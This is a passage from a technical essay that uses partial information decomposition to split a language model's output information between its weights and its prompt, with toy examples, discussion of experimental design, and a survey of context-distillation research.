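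Researchers can also remove the randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the variation between runs "fundamentally unattributable to data". They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so that the training set fully determines the final weights. I(D;Y) and I(W;Y) are then equal. Their method also predicts, without retraining, the effect of removing data. When they dropped random 1% subsets of one language model's fine-tuning data, the predicted and actual test losses had a rank correlation of 0.97. Studying a population of slightly different training sets could therefore take much less compute, at least when the target is something like the loss. But the results would apply to one fixed seed and might differ with another.

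In some kinds of training, it isn't clear what "the data" are. In reinforcement learning, a model often learns from its own attempts at a task, so the examples it learns from depend on its earlier weights. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes three such runs with identical settings but different seeds. All three models acquired the behaviour under study, at strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. A different seed could have changed both which examples each model produced and what it learned from them.

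### What to record as the output

The output could be a single token (a word or part of a word), a complete answer, or a label such as "in French" or "refused". The choice of output can change the result as much as the choice of population does.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five chat products wrote a response. It was right 97.1% of the time from whole responses and about 50% of the time from a single token, compared with 20% for guessing. Fano's inequality gives the minimum information needed to reach these accuracies. Whole responses carry at least 2.07 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the product, and the single token carries at least 0.32 bits.

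Much of this information is about style. In a similar test on smaller models, shuffling the words of each response made little difference to accuracy, so word choice alone can often identify the model. If the target is the whole text, the information attributed to the weights includes the phrases each model tends to use, even when all the models give the same advice. Those differences in phrasing don't count if the target is instead whether the advice is correct.

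The choice of seed can also affect one target but not another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy varied across three seeds, but all three models always reasoned in Greek. In this population, the weights could carry information about whether an answer is right, but they carry none about the language of the reasoning.

Whole responses are also nearly useless as a target in practice, because almost every long response is different. If no two responses in Haase and colleagues' experiment are identical, each occurs with only one of the 12 models and one of the 10 prompts, so a calculation from the raw counts gives 3.58 bits unique to the weights, 3.32 bits unique to the prompt and nothing else. The calculation would give the same figures even if all 12 models were identical and ignored their prompts.

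Analyzing single tokens simplifies the calculation, but each token after the first also depends on the tokens the model has already generated. Those earlier tokens become part of the prompt, and because the weights helped produce them, the two sources are no longer independent.

Labels are usually the most practical target. A label can't contain more information than the response it summarises, but it can contain a different kind. In the AND gate example, half the models can write Polish and half the prompts ask for it. If the full text of each response, whatever its language, shows both whether the model can write Polish and whether the prompt asked for it, BROJA gives 1 bit unique to each source. If each response is reduced to the label "in Polish" or "not in Polish", BROJA gives no unique information, 0.311 bits of shared information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

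### Where sampling noise goes

A PID divides I(W,P;Y), so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing tokens at random. Random choice still affects the parts because it makes real differences between models harder to see. Suppose one model answers yes to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If you pick one of the models at random and record a single answer, the weights carry only 0.029 bits about it, compared with 1 bit if you record the model's most common answer. A single answer is the natural target for a user who will read only one, but a developer studying the models' general tendencies might reasonably prefer the most common answer.

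Setting the models to always choose the most probable token removes most of the randomness, but Haase and colleagues note that the way graphics chips divide up and batch the work can still change the output.

The amount of noise depends on the task. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which tests reasoning, differences between repeated runs account for 0.6% of the variance in a comparison of models and 1.2% in a comparison of reasoning strategies. These shares are far smaller than the sampling shares Haase and colleagues found for creative tasks. But about a quarter of the variance in *ReasonBENCH* is unexplained, and presumably includes changes in individual answers between runs that roughly cancel out in the average.

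### The trigger word

Suppose a developer fine-tunes some models to answer in French if and only if the prompt contains a certain word. The other models never answer in French. Every model gets every prompt. Let W indicate whether the model is fine-tuned, P whether the prompt contains the word, and Y whether the answer is in French.

This is the AND gate again, but the two conditions needn't be equally common. Suppose half the models are tuned and 1% of the prompts contain the word. Then one answer in 200 is in French, so H(Y) = 0.0454 bits. The model and the prompt together determine the language, so I(W,P;Y) is also 0.0454 bits.

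If you know only the prompt, you are uncertain whether the answer will be in French when the prompt contains the word, because the odds are then even. The prompt contains the word 1% of the time, so 0.01 bits of uncertainty remain on average and I(P;Y) = 0.0354 bits. If you know only the model, you are uncertain when the model is tuned, because it then has a 1% chance of answering in French. That leaves 0.0404 bits on average, so I(W;Y) = 0.0050 bits.

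Here BROJA can preserve both tables while pairing a tuned model with every prompt that contains the word. Knowing the model then adds nothing to knowing the prompt, so the weights have no unique information. The shared information is 0.0050 bits, the prompt's unique information is 0.0354 − 0.0050 = 0.0304 bits, and the synergy is the remaining 0.0100 bits.

Other frequencies give very different results:

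| Models tuned | Prompts with the word | Total | Unique to weights | Unique to prompt | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.0454 | 0 | 0.0304 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.0454 | 0.0304 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1% | 0.0808 | 0 | 0.0808 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the 0.0304 bits of unique information come from the weights instead of the prompt. Only the different proportions cause this change, since tuned and untuned models each behave exactly the same way in every row.

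The choice of BROJA does not explain this result. Under any non-negative measure, the prompt in the first row has between 0.0304 and 0.0354 bits of unique information, and the weights have at most 0.0050. In the second row, the limits for the prompt and the weights are swapped.

A bet shows what the unique information means. As before, Alice knows which model ran and Bob knows the prompt. In the first row's population, each can take a bet that wins £3 if the answer is in French and loses £1 if it isn't. Bob takes the bet when he sees the word, and gains £1 on average. The word is rarer than a tuned model, so it is a better clue that the answer will be in French. Even a tuned model answers in French only 1% of the time, so Alice should never take the bet.

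A better clue isn't a more important cause, however. In every row, each French answer needed both the word and the fine-tuning.

The totals are small because French answers are rare, so they could mislead someone who cares mainly about those answers. When a French answer occurs in the first row's population, its surprise is log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. Learning that the prompt contained the word accounts for 6.64 bits, and learning that the model was tuned accounts for the other 1 bit. For a rare but serious behaviour, these pointwise figures may be more informative than an average over thousands of ordinary answers.

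### The case for a stated population

An evaluator could reply that the measure is working as intended. Evaluators want to know what matters in the conditions where people will use the models, and those conditions include how often different situations occur.

The reply works well for monitoring. If you want to catch French answers in the first row's population, you can check either the prompts or the models. Flagging every prompt with the word catches all the French answers, and half the flags are correct. Flagging every tuned model also catches them all, but only 1% of the flags are correct. In the second row's population, checking the models would be much better. In both cases, the unique information identifies the better source to check, which a measure that ignored frequencies couldn't do.

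It is less convincing when the frequencies are likely to change. If users discover the word and put it in every prompt, the situation changes from the first row to the last, where all the information is unique to the weights. An evaluation based on prompts from before the change would identify the wrong source. This matters most for safety testing, because an attacker can choose the prompts.

A population of prompts is also often easier to specify than a population of weights. A company can count from its logs how often the word appears in prompts, but if it runs only one model, it has no comparable record of how often the weights might have been different. A developer choosing among ten candidate versions has a real population of models, as does a service that sends requests to several models. For a customer with one model, an experimenter has to invent the alternative weights.

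An invented population can still be useful if it represents a specific comparison. Running equal numbers of tuned and untuned models on a company's real prompts would measure how much the fine-tuning matters for those prompts. It wouldn't measure how much training as a whole matters, because both kinds of model would share what they learned in pre-training, such as French.

The equivalent of publishing norms of reaction would be to publish how often each model gives each output to each kind of prompt, along with the decomposition in bits. The trigger-word example would need only four entries.

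## What happens when weights and prompts are not independent

In the trigger-word example, every model got every prompt. That seldom happens in ordinary use, where people choose a model to suit the job, adjust their prompts to suit the model, and hold long conversations in which the model writes much of the text.

PID still applies when weights and prompts are not independent. It accepts any joint distribution of two sources and a target, and its three equations hold however strongly the sources are correlated. But we can't then infer causes from the information it measures. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) point out in *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* that PID can quantify only statistical dependence.

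Suppose two companies sell models that behave identically, both answering in the language of the prompt. French speakers all use one company's model, English speakers all use the other's, and the two groups are equally large. You can tell the language of the answer from either the prompt or which company's model ran, so PID gives 1 bit of shared information. This correctly describes what you can learn, but swapping the two models wouldn't change any of the answers.

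Incomplete records make the problem worse. In this example, the weights add nothing once you know the whole prompt, so I(W;Y|P) is 0, and under any non-negative measure the weights' unique information and the synergy are both 0. But if a researcher records only the prompt's topic, and topic is unrelated to language, the recorded prompt provides 0 bits about the language of the answer. The whole bit then counts as unique information from the weights, even though they have no effect on the language.

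### Synergy minus shared information

Correlation between the sources limits the parts in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Recall that I(W;Y) is the shared information plus the weights' unique information, and that I(W;Y|P) is the synergy plus the same unique information. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

Synergistic − Shared = I(W;Y|P) − I(W;Y)

The chain rule turns the right-hand side into something more useful. If you want to know which model ran, you can look at the output and then the prompt, or at the prompt and then the output. You end up with the same total either way:

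I(W;Y) + I(W;P|Y) = I(W;P) + I(W;Y|P)

Rearranging this gives:

Synergistic − Shared = I(W;P|Y) − I(W;P)

I(W;P) measures how much the prompt reveals about which model is running. I(W;P|Y) measures how much it reveals to someone who has already seen the output. Pica and colleagues note that the difference between shared and synergistic information is the same whichever of the three variables is the target.

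If weights and prompts are independent, I(W;P) is 0, and synergy minus shared information equals I(W;P|Y). Conditional mutual information can't be negative, so there must be at least as much synergy as shared information. In the AND gate, for example, suppose you see an answer that isn't in Polish. If you then learn that the prompt asked for Polish, you can infer that the model can't write it. The weights and prompt are therefore dependent once the output is known, and I(W;P|Y) is 0.189 bits. BROJA and Hi-Fi both give this difference, BROJA with 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.311 bits of shared information, and Hi-Fi with 0.189 bits of synergy and no shared information.

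A crossed design gives every prompt to every model, which makes weights and prompts independent. Independence guarantees at least as much synergy as shared information, so finding more synergy in such an experiment is not evidence about the models. But if records of ordinary use contain more shared information than synergy, the models and prompts must be correlated, and I(W;P) must be at least as large as the difference.

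### Two origins of shared information

The AND gate's inputs are independent, so any information they share about the output comes from the gate itself. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) named this "mechanistic redundancy" in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* and explained how it can happen. If either input is 0, the output must be 0. Seeing a 0 in one input therefore gives the same information about the output as seeing a 0 in the other, though it reveals nothing about the unseen input. Harder and colleagues use "source redundancy" for shared information that comes from a correlation between the inputs.

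They illustrate the difference with two dice, each numbered from 0 to 5. The output is the second die plus a multiple of the first. If the multiple is 1, the output is the sum of the dice, and a high roll on either die makes a high output more likely, so independent dice have some shared information about the output. If the multiple is 6, every pair of rolls gives a different output, and the shared information falls to 0. But if the dice always match, the shared information is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits whatever the multiple, because the correlation means that either die alone determines the output.

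Harder and colleagues argue, contrary to other researchers, that independent sources can share information about an output, because two observations can change your beliefs about it in the same way without being connected to each other. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) points out that no measure can allow this mechanistic redundancy, assign zero shared information to the two-bit copy, and guarantee that simplifying the output never increases the shared information. BROJA lacks that guarantee, which is why replacing full responses with the label "in Polish" or "not in Polish" raised its shared information from 0 to 0.311 bits in the previous section.

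Harder and colleagues don't give a rigorous way to separate source redundancy from mechanistic redundancy when both are present. Pica and colleagues offer a way, by repeating the decomposition with each of the three variables as the target. They count shared information about the output as source redundancy only to the extent that it reappears as shared information when one of the sources is the target. Source redundancy defined this way can't exceed I(W;P). The rest is "non-source" redundancy, which never exceeds the synergy. Pica and colleagues equate non-source redundancy with mechanistic redundancy only where the sources are known to produce the target, since statistics alone can't establish that. This condition holds for a single answer from a language model.

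### The trigger word in correlated use

In the trigger-word example, half the models are tuned and half the prompts contain the word. The rows of the following table differ only in which models get the prompts with the word. BROJA gives zero unique information in every row, because the weights and the prompt always have the same joint distribution with the output.

| Prompts with the word that go to tuned models | I(W;P) | Total | Shared | Synergistic |
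|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.469 | 0.108 | 0.361 |
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.971 | 0.610 | 0.361 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If users of tuned models always type the word and nobody else does, the 0.5 bits of synergy disappear and the shared information rises to 1 bit. Every non-negative measure gives this result, because the two sources have become identical. The models themselves have not changed, and a French answer still requires both the word and the fine-tuning.

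Correlation between weights and prompts can raise or lower the shared information. When only 20% of the prompts with the word reach tuned models, the shared information is lower than when weights and prompts are independent. When none do, no answer is in French, so there is no information to decompose.

When the figure is 80%, the shared information comes from both the correlation and the mechanism. I(W;P) is 0.278 bits, so by Pica and colleagues' definition, at most 0.278 of the 0.610 shared bits are source redundancy. At least 0.332 bits come from the mechanism, which is the way the model and the word combine.

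BROJA's search also pairs tuned models with the word, but its pairings give different results from these users' pairings. The search keeps French answers at a quarter of the total, so half of its hypothetical pairings don't produce French. Real users who pair a tuned model with the word always get French, which raises the proportion of French answers to a half.

When geneticists divide up variance, they give correlation its own term, the covariance. In the earlier example about extra paragraphs, if the prompts that ask for an example go only to the models that add caveats, the weights and the prompt each account for 25% of the variance, and their covariance accounts for the other 50%. PID has no separate term for correlation, so the effects of correlation are mixed into the terms it does have.

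### How prompts come to depend on models

Behavioural geneticists distinguish three kinds of correlation between genes and environments. A passive correlation arises when children get both their genes and their environment from the same parents. Musical parents, for example, may pass on musical genes and keep instruments in the house. An evocative correlation arises when other people respond to a child's traits, as when a teacher offers extra lessons to a talented pupil. An active correlation arises when the child seeks out an environment, perhaps by joining an orchestra. All three have counterparts in the use of language models.

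A developer who trains a model and also writes its system instructions is in the same position as the musical parents. So is a company that trains a model on its own documents and then has a search tool retrieve passages from them. Across several such companies, one could tell from either the weights or the retrieved text alone whose documents were used.

Test questions that appeared in the training data don't by themselves make the weights and prompts dependent. Fouilhé and colleagues found in 2026 that models differ in what they have memorized, but if every model takes the same test, the design is crossed and the weights and prompts are still independent. Suppose a model can answer a hard question only if the question comes from an old test and the model trained on that test. This is the AND gate with independent sources. The sources become dependent if the choice of test depends on the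 model, for instance because each developer reports results only on tests that its model trained on.

Evocative correlations arise when people learn what a model is good at and prompt it accordingly. The 2026 creativity experiment by Haase and colleagues crossed models with prompts, but anyone who knew how well Grok 4.1 did with the "persona" prompt would have good reason to pair the two. Choosing a model to suit the prompt also correlates weights with prompts. The interaction that Fradkin and colleagues found in 2026 means users can gain by sending different requests to different models.

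People who successfully match models and prompts can remove the variation that PID measures. In the earlier population, half the models repeat the yes or no in their prompt and half reverse it, and a crossed design gives 1 bit of synergy. If users who want a yes learn to give "yes" to the repeating models and "no" to the reversing ones, every answer is yes, so all the parts of the decomposition are 0.

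An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, creates an active correlation when it decides which files to open or what to search for. An ordinary conversation has a similar effect, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. In Sun and colleagues' 2025 test of five chat products, a whole response carried at least 2.07 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the product. From the second turn of a similar conversation onwards, the prompt contains such a response, so I(W;P) is at least 2.07 bits. That leaves at most 0.25 bits for I(W;Y|P), which is the weights' unique information plus all of the synergy. This limit applies to every later reply, however differently the five products behave, because the prompt already contains most of the information needed to identify the product.

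Organisms also change their environments in ways that affect later generations, which biologists call niche construction. The usual example is the beaver, whose dams create the ponds where its descendants live. Models' outputs likewise end up in web pages, shared code and records of conversations, where later models may read them or train on them. A company might also move its customers' conversations from the context into the weights, a step that the measure in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) might support. If the customers then kept sending similar requests, past prompts resembling the new ones would have shaped the weights.

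### Crossing every model with every prompt

A crossed design removes these correlations, because the experimenter decides which model gets which prompt. I(W;Y) then measures the effect of setting the weights, and is much like the causal specificity that Griffiths and colleagues defined for genes.

Researchers can sometimes get the same result from existing records. If every model has received every kind of prompt at least occasionally, and the records include the models' full inputs, researchers can calculate how often each model gives each output to each kind of prompt, then recalculate the bits as if models and prompts had been independent. In the trigger-word table, this works for the 80% row, where all four combinations of model and prompt occur.

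It doesn't work for the 100% row. Those records contain only tuned models that got the word and answered in French, and other models that didn't get the word and didn't answer in French. Four different rules would produce exactly the same records, and a crossed design gives different results for most of them:

| When the models answer in French | Records of use | Crossed design |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model and the word | 1 bit shared | 0.311 shared, 0.5 synergistic |
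| Tuned model or the word | 1 bit shared | 0.311 shared, 0.5 synergistic |
| Tuned model, whatever the prompt | 1 bit shared | 1 bit unique to weights |
| The word, whatever the model | 1 bit shared | 1 bit unique to prompt |

To find out which rule applies, someone has to run a combination that users never tried.

The crossed result describes the experimenter's distribution, though, which may be a poor guide to what users will see. Half the answers in the 100% row are in French, compared with a quarter when the same models and prompts are crossed. The gap could be much larger for a safety test. Suppose there are ten models and ten attack prompts, and each prompt gets a harmful answer from only one model, a different one each time. A crossed test finds that 10% of attempts succeed, but attackers who know which model they face and choose the matching prompt succeed every time. An evaluator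 therefore needs crossed results to learn how each model responds to each prompt, and realistic pairings to estimate how often those responses will occur in use.

An experimenter who crosses models with prompts must also choose how often each model and prompt appears. One option is to keep their frequencies from real use and remove only the correlation between them. In *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead make every combination of source values equally likely. This is reasonable for a network of on/off switches, but it makes no sense for whole prompts, because almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish. An experimenter would first have to draw up a list of sensible prompts.

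Yang and colleagues also claim that the shared information is 0 when the weights and prompt are independent. The unique information is then I(W;Y) for the weights and I(P;Y) for the prompt, and the rest of the total information is synergy. For the AND gate, this gives the same result as Hi-Fi.

Their proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes the chain rule for the output alongside Williams and Beer's basic requirements, and Liardi and colleagues prove that no measure can satisfy both. Independence rules out source redundancy, but whether it rules out mechanistic redundancy still depends on the measure. Their synergy is still well defined. For two independent sources it equals I(W;P|Y), which by the identity above is synergy minus shared information under any measure.

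An earlier paper, *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (Yang, Pan and Zhang, 2025), applied the same calculation to a system and its environment to measure how flexibly living things respond to their surroundings. Yang, Pan and Zhang used 63 published models of gene regulation, in which each gene is either on or off. Among patterns of three genes, feedback loops had the highest synergy with their environment. They consider it an advantage that the result doesn't depend on the system's starting conditions, unlike mutual information calculated from the system's observed history.

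Making every state equally likely is still a choice of background, and a different background can change the decomposition. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) describes a row of cells in which each cell switches on when exactly one of its two neighbours is on. If the neighbours are on at random half the time, controlling the cell requires setting both. If all the cells start off, switching on either neighbour is enough. Control is entirely synergistic in the first case and entirely shared in the second, even though the rule is the same.

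### Long conversations

Crossing is harder when the model writes part of its own context. To give every model the same conversation histories, an experimenter has to show each model replies that another model wrote. Those replies may be unlike its own, so its next reply may be unlike anything its users would see. The experimenter can instead fix only the opening prompt, let each conversation run, and treat everything after the opening as part of the process that leads to the output. This also gives independent sources, but the decomposition then measures what the weights and the opening prompt tell us about the output, rather than the weights and the whole conversation so far.

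Suppose half the models begin in French and half in English, whatever the opening prompt, and every model then continues in the language of the conversation so far. The output is the language of the tenth reply. If the experimenter gives every model the same set of nine-reply conversations, half in each language, the prompt determines the output and has 1 bit of unique information about it. If the conversations run freely from the same set of opening prompts, the weights have that bit instead. Both experiments are crossed, and both results are correct, because the weights affect the tenth reply only by setting the language of the first.

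Identical twins tend to evoke and choose more similar environments than fraternal twins do. Twin studies usually count the effects of those environments as genetic, which raises the estimate of heritability. Similarly, when an AI agent picks its own files, letting the task run freely attributes the consequences of those choices to the weights. A developer who wants to know whether a different model would have finished the job probably wants this total effect. Someone investigating whether a particular file misled the agent would do better to hold the earlier steps fixed and change the file.

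Free-running conversations also need a person or a second language model to play the user. People may respond differently to different models, which is part of what the experimenter wants to capture, but repeating the conversations hundreds of times with people is expensive. A language model is cheaper, but the results then depend on how well it imitates people.

### Measures based on interventions

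Some researchers have tried to put interventions into the definition of the parts instead of the design of the experiment. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2024), in *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition*, define unique information with what they call a do-operation, after Judea Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions. They replace W with an imaginary version, W′. For each output, W′ has the same probabilities as W, but once you know the output, W′ reveals nothing more about the prompt. Then:

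Unique to W = I(W′;Y|P)

Shared = I(W′;P)

For the AND gate, the shared information is 0.082 bits, the same as under the dependency measure. Unlike BROJA, the formula doesn't need a search, and its results change smoothly with the probabilities.

However, Lyu and colleagues' operation resets the probabilities of the output by calculation, without intervening on the weights or the prompt or running any model under new conditions. The result depends only on the two tables that BROJA uses, so for the records that fit four different rules, it gives the same 1 bit of shared information whichever rule is true.

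The measure can also assign unique information to identical sources, which Liardi and colleagues consider a major shortcoming. Suppose that users of tuned models always type the word and nobody else does, and that tuned models answer in French 90% of the time and the others 10%. Anyone who knows the prompt knows which kind of model ran, so neither source can supply anything that the other lacks. But W′ matches the prompt only 82% of the time, and the formula gives each source 0.211 bits of unique information. The shared information is 0.320 bits, so the synergy must be −0.211 bits for the parts to add up to the total.

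Lyu and colleagues prove that their measure of synergy can't be negative if the sources fully determine the output. They suggest that negative values might make sense in other cases, since cooperation doesn't always improve results. But they don't say why this explanation should be needed only when the output is partly random. A language model's output usually is partly random, so the problem would arise often.

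Jansma argues that a causal decomposition can't come from observed probabilities alone, so he decomposes the effects of interventions instead. He defines a source's effect as the largest change in the average output that resetting the source could cause. The shared effect is the smaller of the two sources' effects, and each source's unique effect is its own effect minus the shared effect. The synergistic effect is the largest change that resetting both sources could cause, minus the shared and unique effects. None of these can be negative.

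This calculation needs to know why the sources are correlated. Take the population in which tuned models always get the word and other models never do, with no randomness. The effects are changes in the probability of a French answer:

| Why the word and the tuned models go together | Shared | Unique to weights | Unique to prompt | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies both | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
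| Users type the word because they have a tuned model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A service sends prompts with the word to tuned models | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the developer supplies both the model and the prompts, swapping in a tuned model does not change the prompts. Half of them contain the word, so the probability of a French answer rises from 0 to 0.5. If users type the word because they have a tuned model, the swap also changes what they type, and the probability rises from 0 to 1. If a service chooses the model, adding the word to a prompt changes which model answers it. The models and the records of use are identical in all three cases.

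Jansma's method has its own arbitrary choices. It treats the smaller effect as the shared one, as minimum mutual information does. He acknowledges that critics have called that measure too simple, and other definitions would divide the effects differently. Because the method uses the largest possible change, a source counts heavily even if nobody would ever set it to the values that produce that change. The output also has to be a number, such as a probability or a score. Jansma tried the method on a language model that rates how positive a sentence is, adding words to openings such as "this movie is". "Not bad" showed strong positive synergy, and "horribly bad" showed mostly shared negative effects. The sources were words in the prompt, and the weights stayed fixed.

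## Moving an instruction between the prompt and the weights

Suppose a company wants its customer-service model to quote prices in euros. It can put this rule in the system instructions or train the model to follow it without being prompted. Customers may get the same answers either way, but a PID attributes the euro pricing to the prompt in the first case and to the weights in the second. Critics could therefore object that the decomposition partly measures where the company chose to put the rule.

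### One rule in two places

Suppose the model quotes prices in dollars by default. At first all copies of the model are identical, and the company includes a rule to use another currency in the prompt for half of all conversations. The prompt then determines the currency, so it has 1 bit of unique information about which currency the model uses.

The company later deletes the rule from its prompts, trains it into half of its copies of the model, and assigns conversations to copies at random. Half the prices are still in euros and the total information is still 1 bit, but that bit is now unique to the weights. Every non-negative measure gives these results.

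The company could also use both methods at once:

| Where the rule is | Prices in euros | Unique to weights | Unique to prompt | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prompts | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the copies | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each, crossed | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Half of each, always together | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of each, never together | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

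The third row, which uses BROJA, is the AND gate again, because a price is in dollars only if the rule is missing from both the weights and the prompt. In the last row, the company prompts only the copies it hasn't trained, so every price is in euros and there is no information to decompose.

The third and fourth rows assume that a trained copy still quotes euros when it also reads the rule. If reading the rule made trained copies go back to dollars, the crossed design would give an exclusive-or, with 1 bit of synergy. A milder version of this reversal happens in practice.

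### Context distillation

The usual way to move text from a prompt into the weights is context distillation, which trains a model to act without a prompt as it did with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an early version, meant to save the computing power and limited input space that a prompt uses. Training the model on the words of the prompt wouldn't have the same effect, because the model would learn to produce similar text instead of responding as if it had been given the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) presents a more general framework, in which distilling one fixed prompt is a special case.

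The basic method has four steps:

1. Collect questions to which the instruction is relevant.
2. Give them to the model along with the instruction. This version is the teacher.
3. Give the same questions to a second copy, the student, without the instruction. Compare the probabilities that teacher and student assign to each possible next token of the answer.
4. Adjust the student's weights to make the probabilities more alike, and repeat.

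The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher gives token y a probability of p(y) and the student gives it q(y), the divergence is:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂[p(y)/q(y)]

The divergence is the average extra surprise of someone who expects the student's probabilities but sees the teacher's choices. If the teacher picks euros 90% of the time and the student 50%, the divergence is 0.531 bits. It is 0 only when the probabilities are identical.

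In the older method, the student learns from answers the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead had the student write the answers without the instruction, while the teacher assessed each token with the instruction in its prompt. They also reversed the divergence to D(q‖p), which pushes the student towards answers that are likely under the teacher, instead of making it cover all the teacher's possible answers.

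One test used a system prompt designed for medical questions. A small Llama model answered 59.4% of the questions correctly without the prompt and 66.4% with it. Without the prompt, the model scored 71.0% after ordinary distillation and 76.3% after the new method.

A perfect copy of the prompted model would have scored 66.4%. The student scored higher, so it learned more than the prompt's effect, perhaps because it practised on similar questions. Both methods beat the prompted model for all three models tested, on medical questions and on a second task about harmful content. The higher scores are useful to a company, but they also mean that distillation does more than move an instruction into the weights.

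Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested the effect of giving a distilled model its old prompt again. In 8 of 14 settings, the prompt lowered the model's accuracy and overturned many correct answers. In the worst medical case, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 65.3%, and the model gave wrong answers to 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without the prompt. The researchers used only one training seed, so the exact sizes of these effects may not be reliable.

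Their explanation is that distillation trains the student only without the prompt, so nothing controls how it behaves with the prompt. When they added a penalty for answering differently with and without the prompt, the same model scored 74.7% without it and 75.3% with it. In the euro example, the training method could therefore change the decomposition in the third row even if it didn't change the one in the second.

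### Context as an implicit change of weights

Some mathematical results show that, for each token a model processes, a change to the weights could have had the same effect as the context. This seems to make the boundary between the prompt and the weights even less definite.

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from the current token with information from earlier ones. The result then goes into a small network, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, M. Let a be the attention layer's result without the context and a_C its result with the context. The block normally calculates M·a_C. To get the same result from a, you need a change ΔM such that:

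(M + ΔM)a = M·a_C

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the smallest such change is:

ΔM = M(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖ is its length. The formula works as long as a isn't zero. The change has rank 1, meaning that every row of ΔM is a multiple of the same row.

With single numbers instead of vectors, suppose M = 4, a = 2 and a_C = 3. The model calculates 4 × 3 = 12 with the context and 4 × 2 = 8 without it. Raising M to 6 gives 6 × 2 = 12 without the context.

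Dherin and colleagues extend the proof to stacks of blocks in which part of the signal bypasses each layer. For these, the weight change also needs an added vector. They checked the result in a 10-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extend the result to the designs used in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and other current models. They tested it on a small Gemma model, recalculating the weight change for every token. With high-precision arithmetic, the altered model without the context always chose the same token as the original model with it. In a common lower-precision format, the two models agreed 87.5% of the time, or 100% with a more stable version of the formula.

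The weight change that reproduces a prompt's effect depends on the token, so a prompt is not simply a temporary change of weights. If another token has a = 5 and a_C = 6, M has to be 4.8 instead of 6, and no single value works for both tokens. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise finds a different change for each position in the text. Finding each change also requires running the model with the context first, and the model never makes these changes itself.

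It also isn't very surprising that a suitable change exists for one token. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many changes would work. The company needs one change that works for every question a customer might ask, and the theorem doesn't provide that.

Treating the altered weights as the source W would also be a mistake in a PID, because they depend on the prompt. The two sources would then be correlated even if every model got every prompt.

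Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for a single change that could replace an instruction. They ran a small Gemma model on example answers with and without the instruction, recorded the differences in each attention layer, and found the fixed change that best fitted them all. These are the model's accuracies:

| Task | With the instruction | With the fixed change instead |
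|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

Recall of the invented entries got much worse when the questions had a different form from those used to calculate the change. So a fixed change can replace some instructions almost exactly, but a change that works for one task or form of question may not work for another.

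When the copying is imperfect, some of the information is lost instead of moving. If the company's trained copies quoted euros only 90% of the time, the weights would carry 0.76 bits about the currency instead of 1 bit.

### Turning documents into weights

Ordinary context distillation requires a new training run for each text. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network that reads a document and, in one step, produces an adapter, which is a small set of weights to add to the model's own. This took less than a second, while distillation with automatically generated questions took more than 100 seconds. On questions about short passages, the model scored 82.5% as high with the adapter as it did when reading the passage.

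Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, built a newer system that produces 21.2 million added weights per document. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how well their words matched a reference answer:

| Test | No document | Document as added weights | Document in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one passage (SQuAD) | 15.1 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 20.7 | 28.7 | 65.2 |

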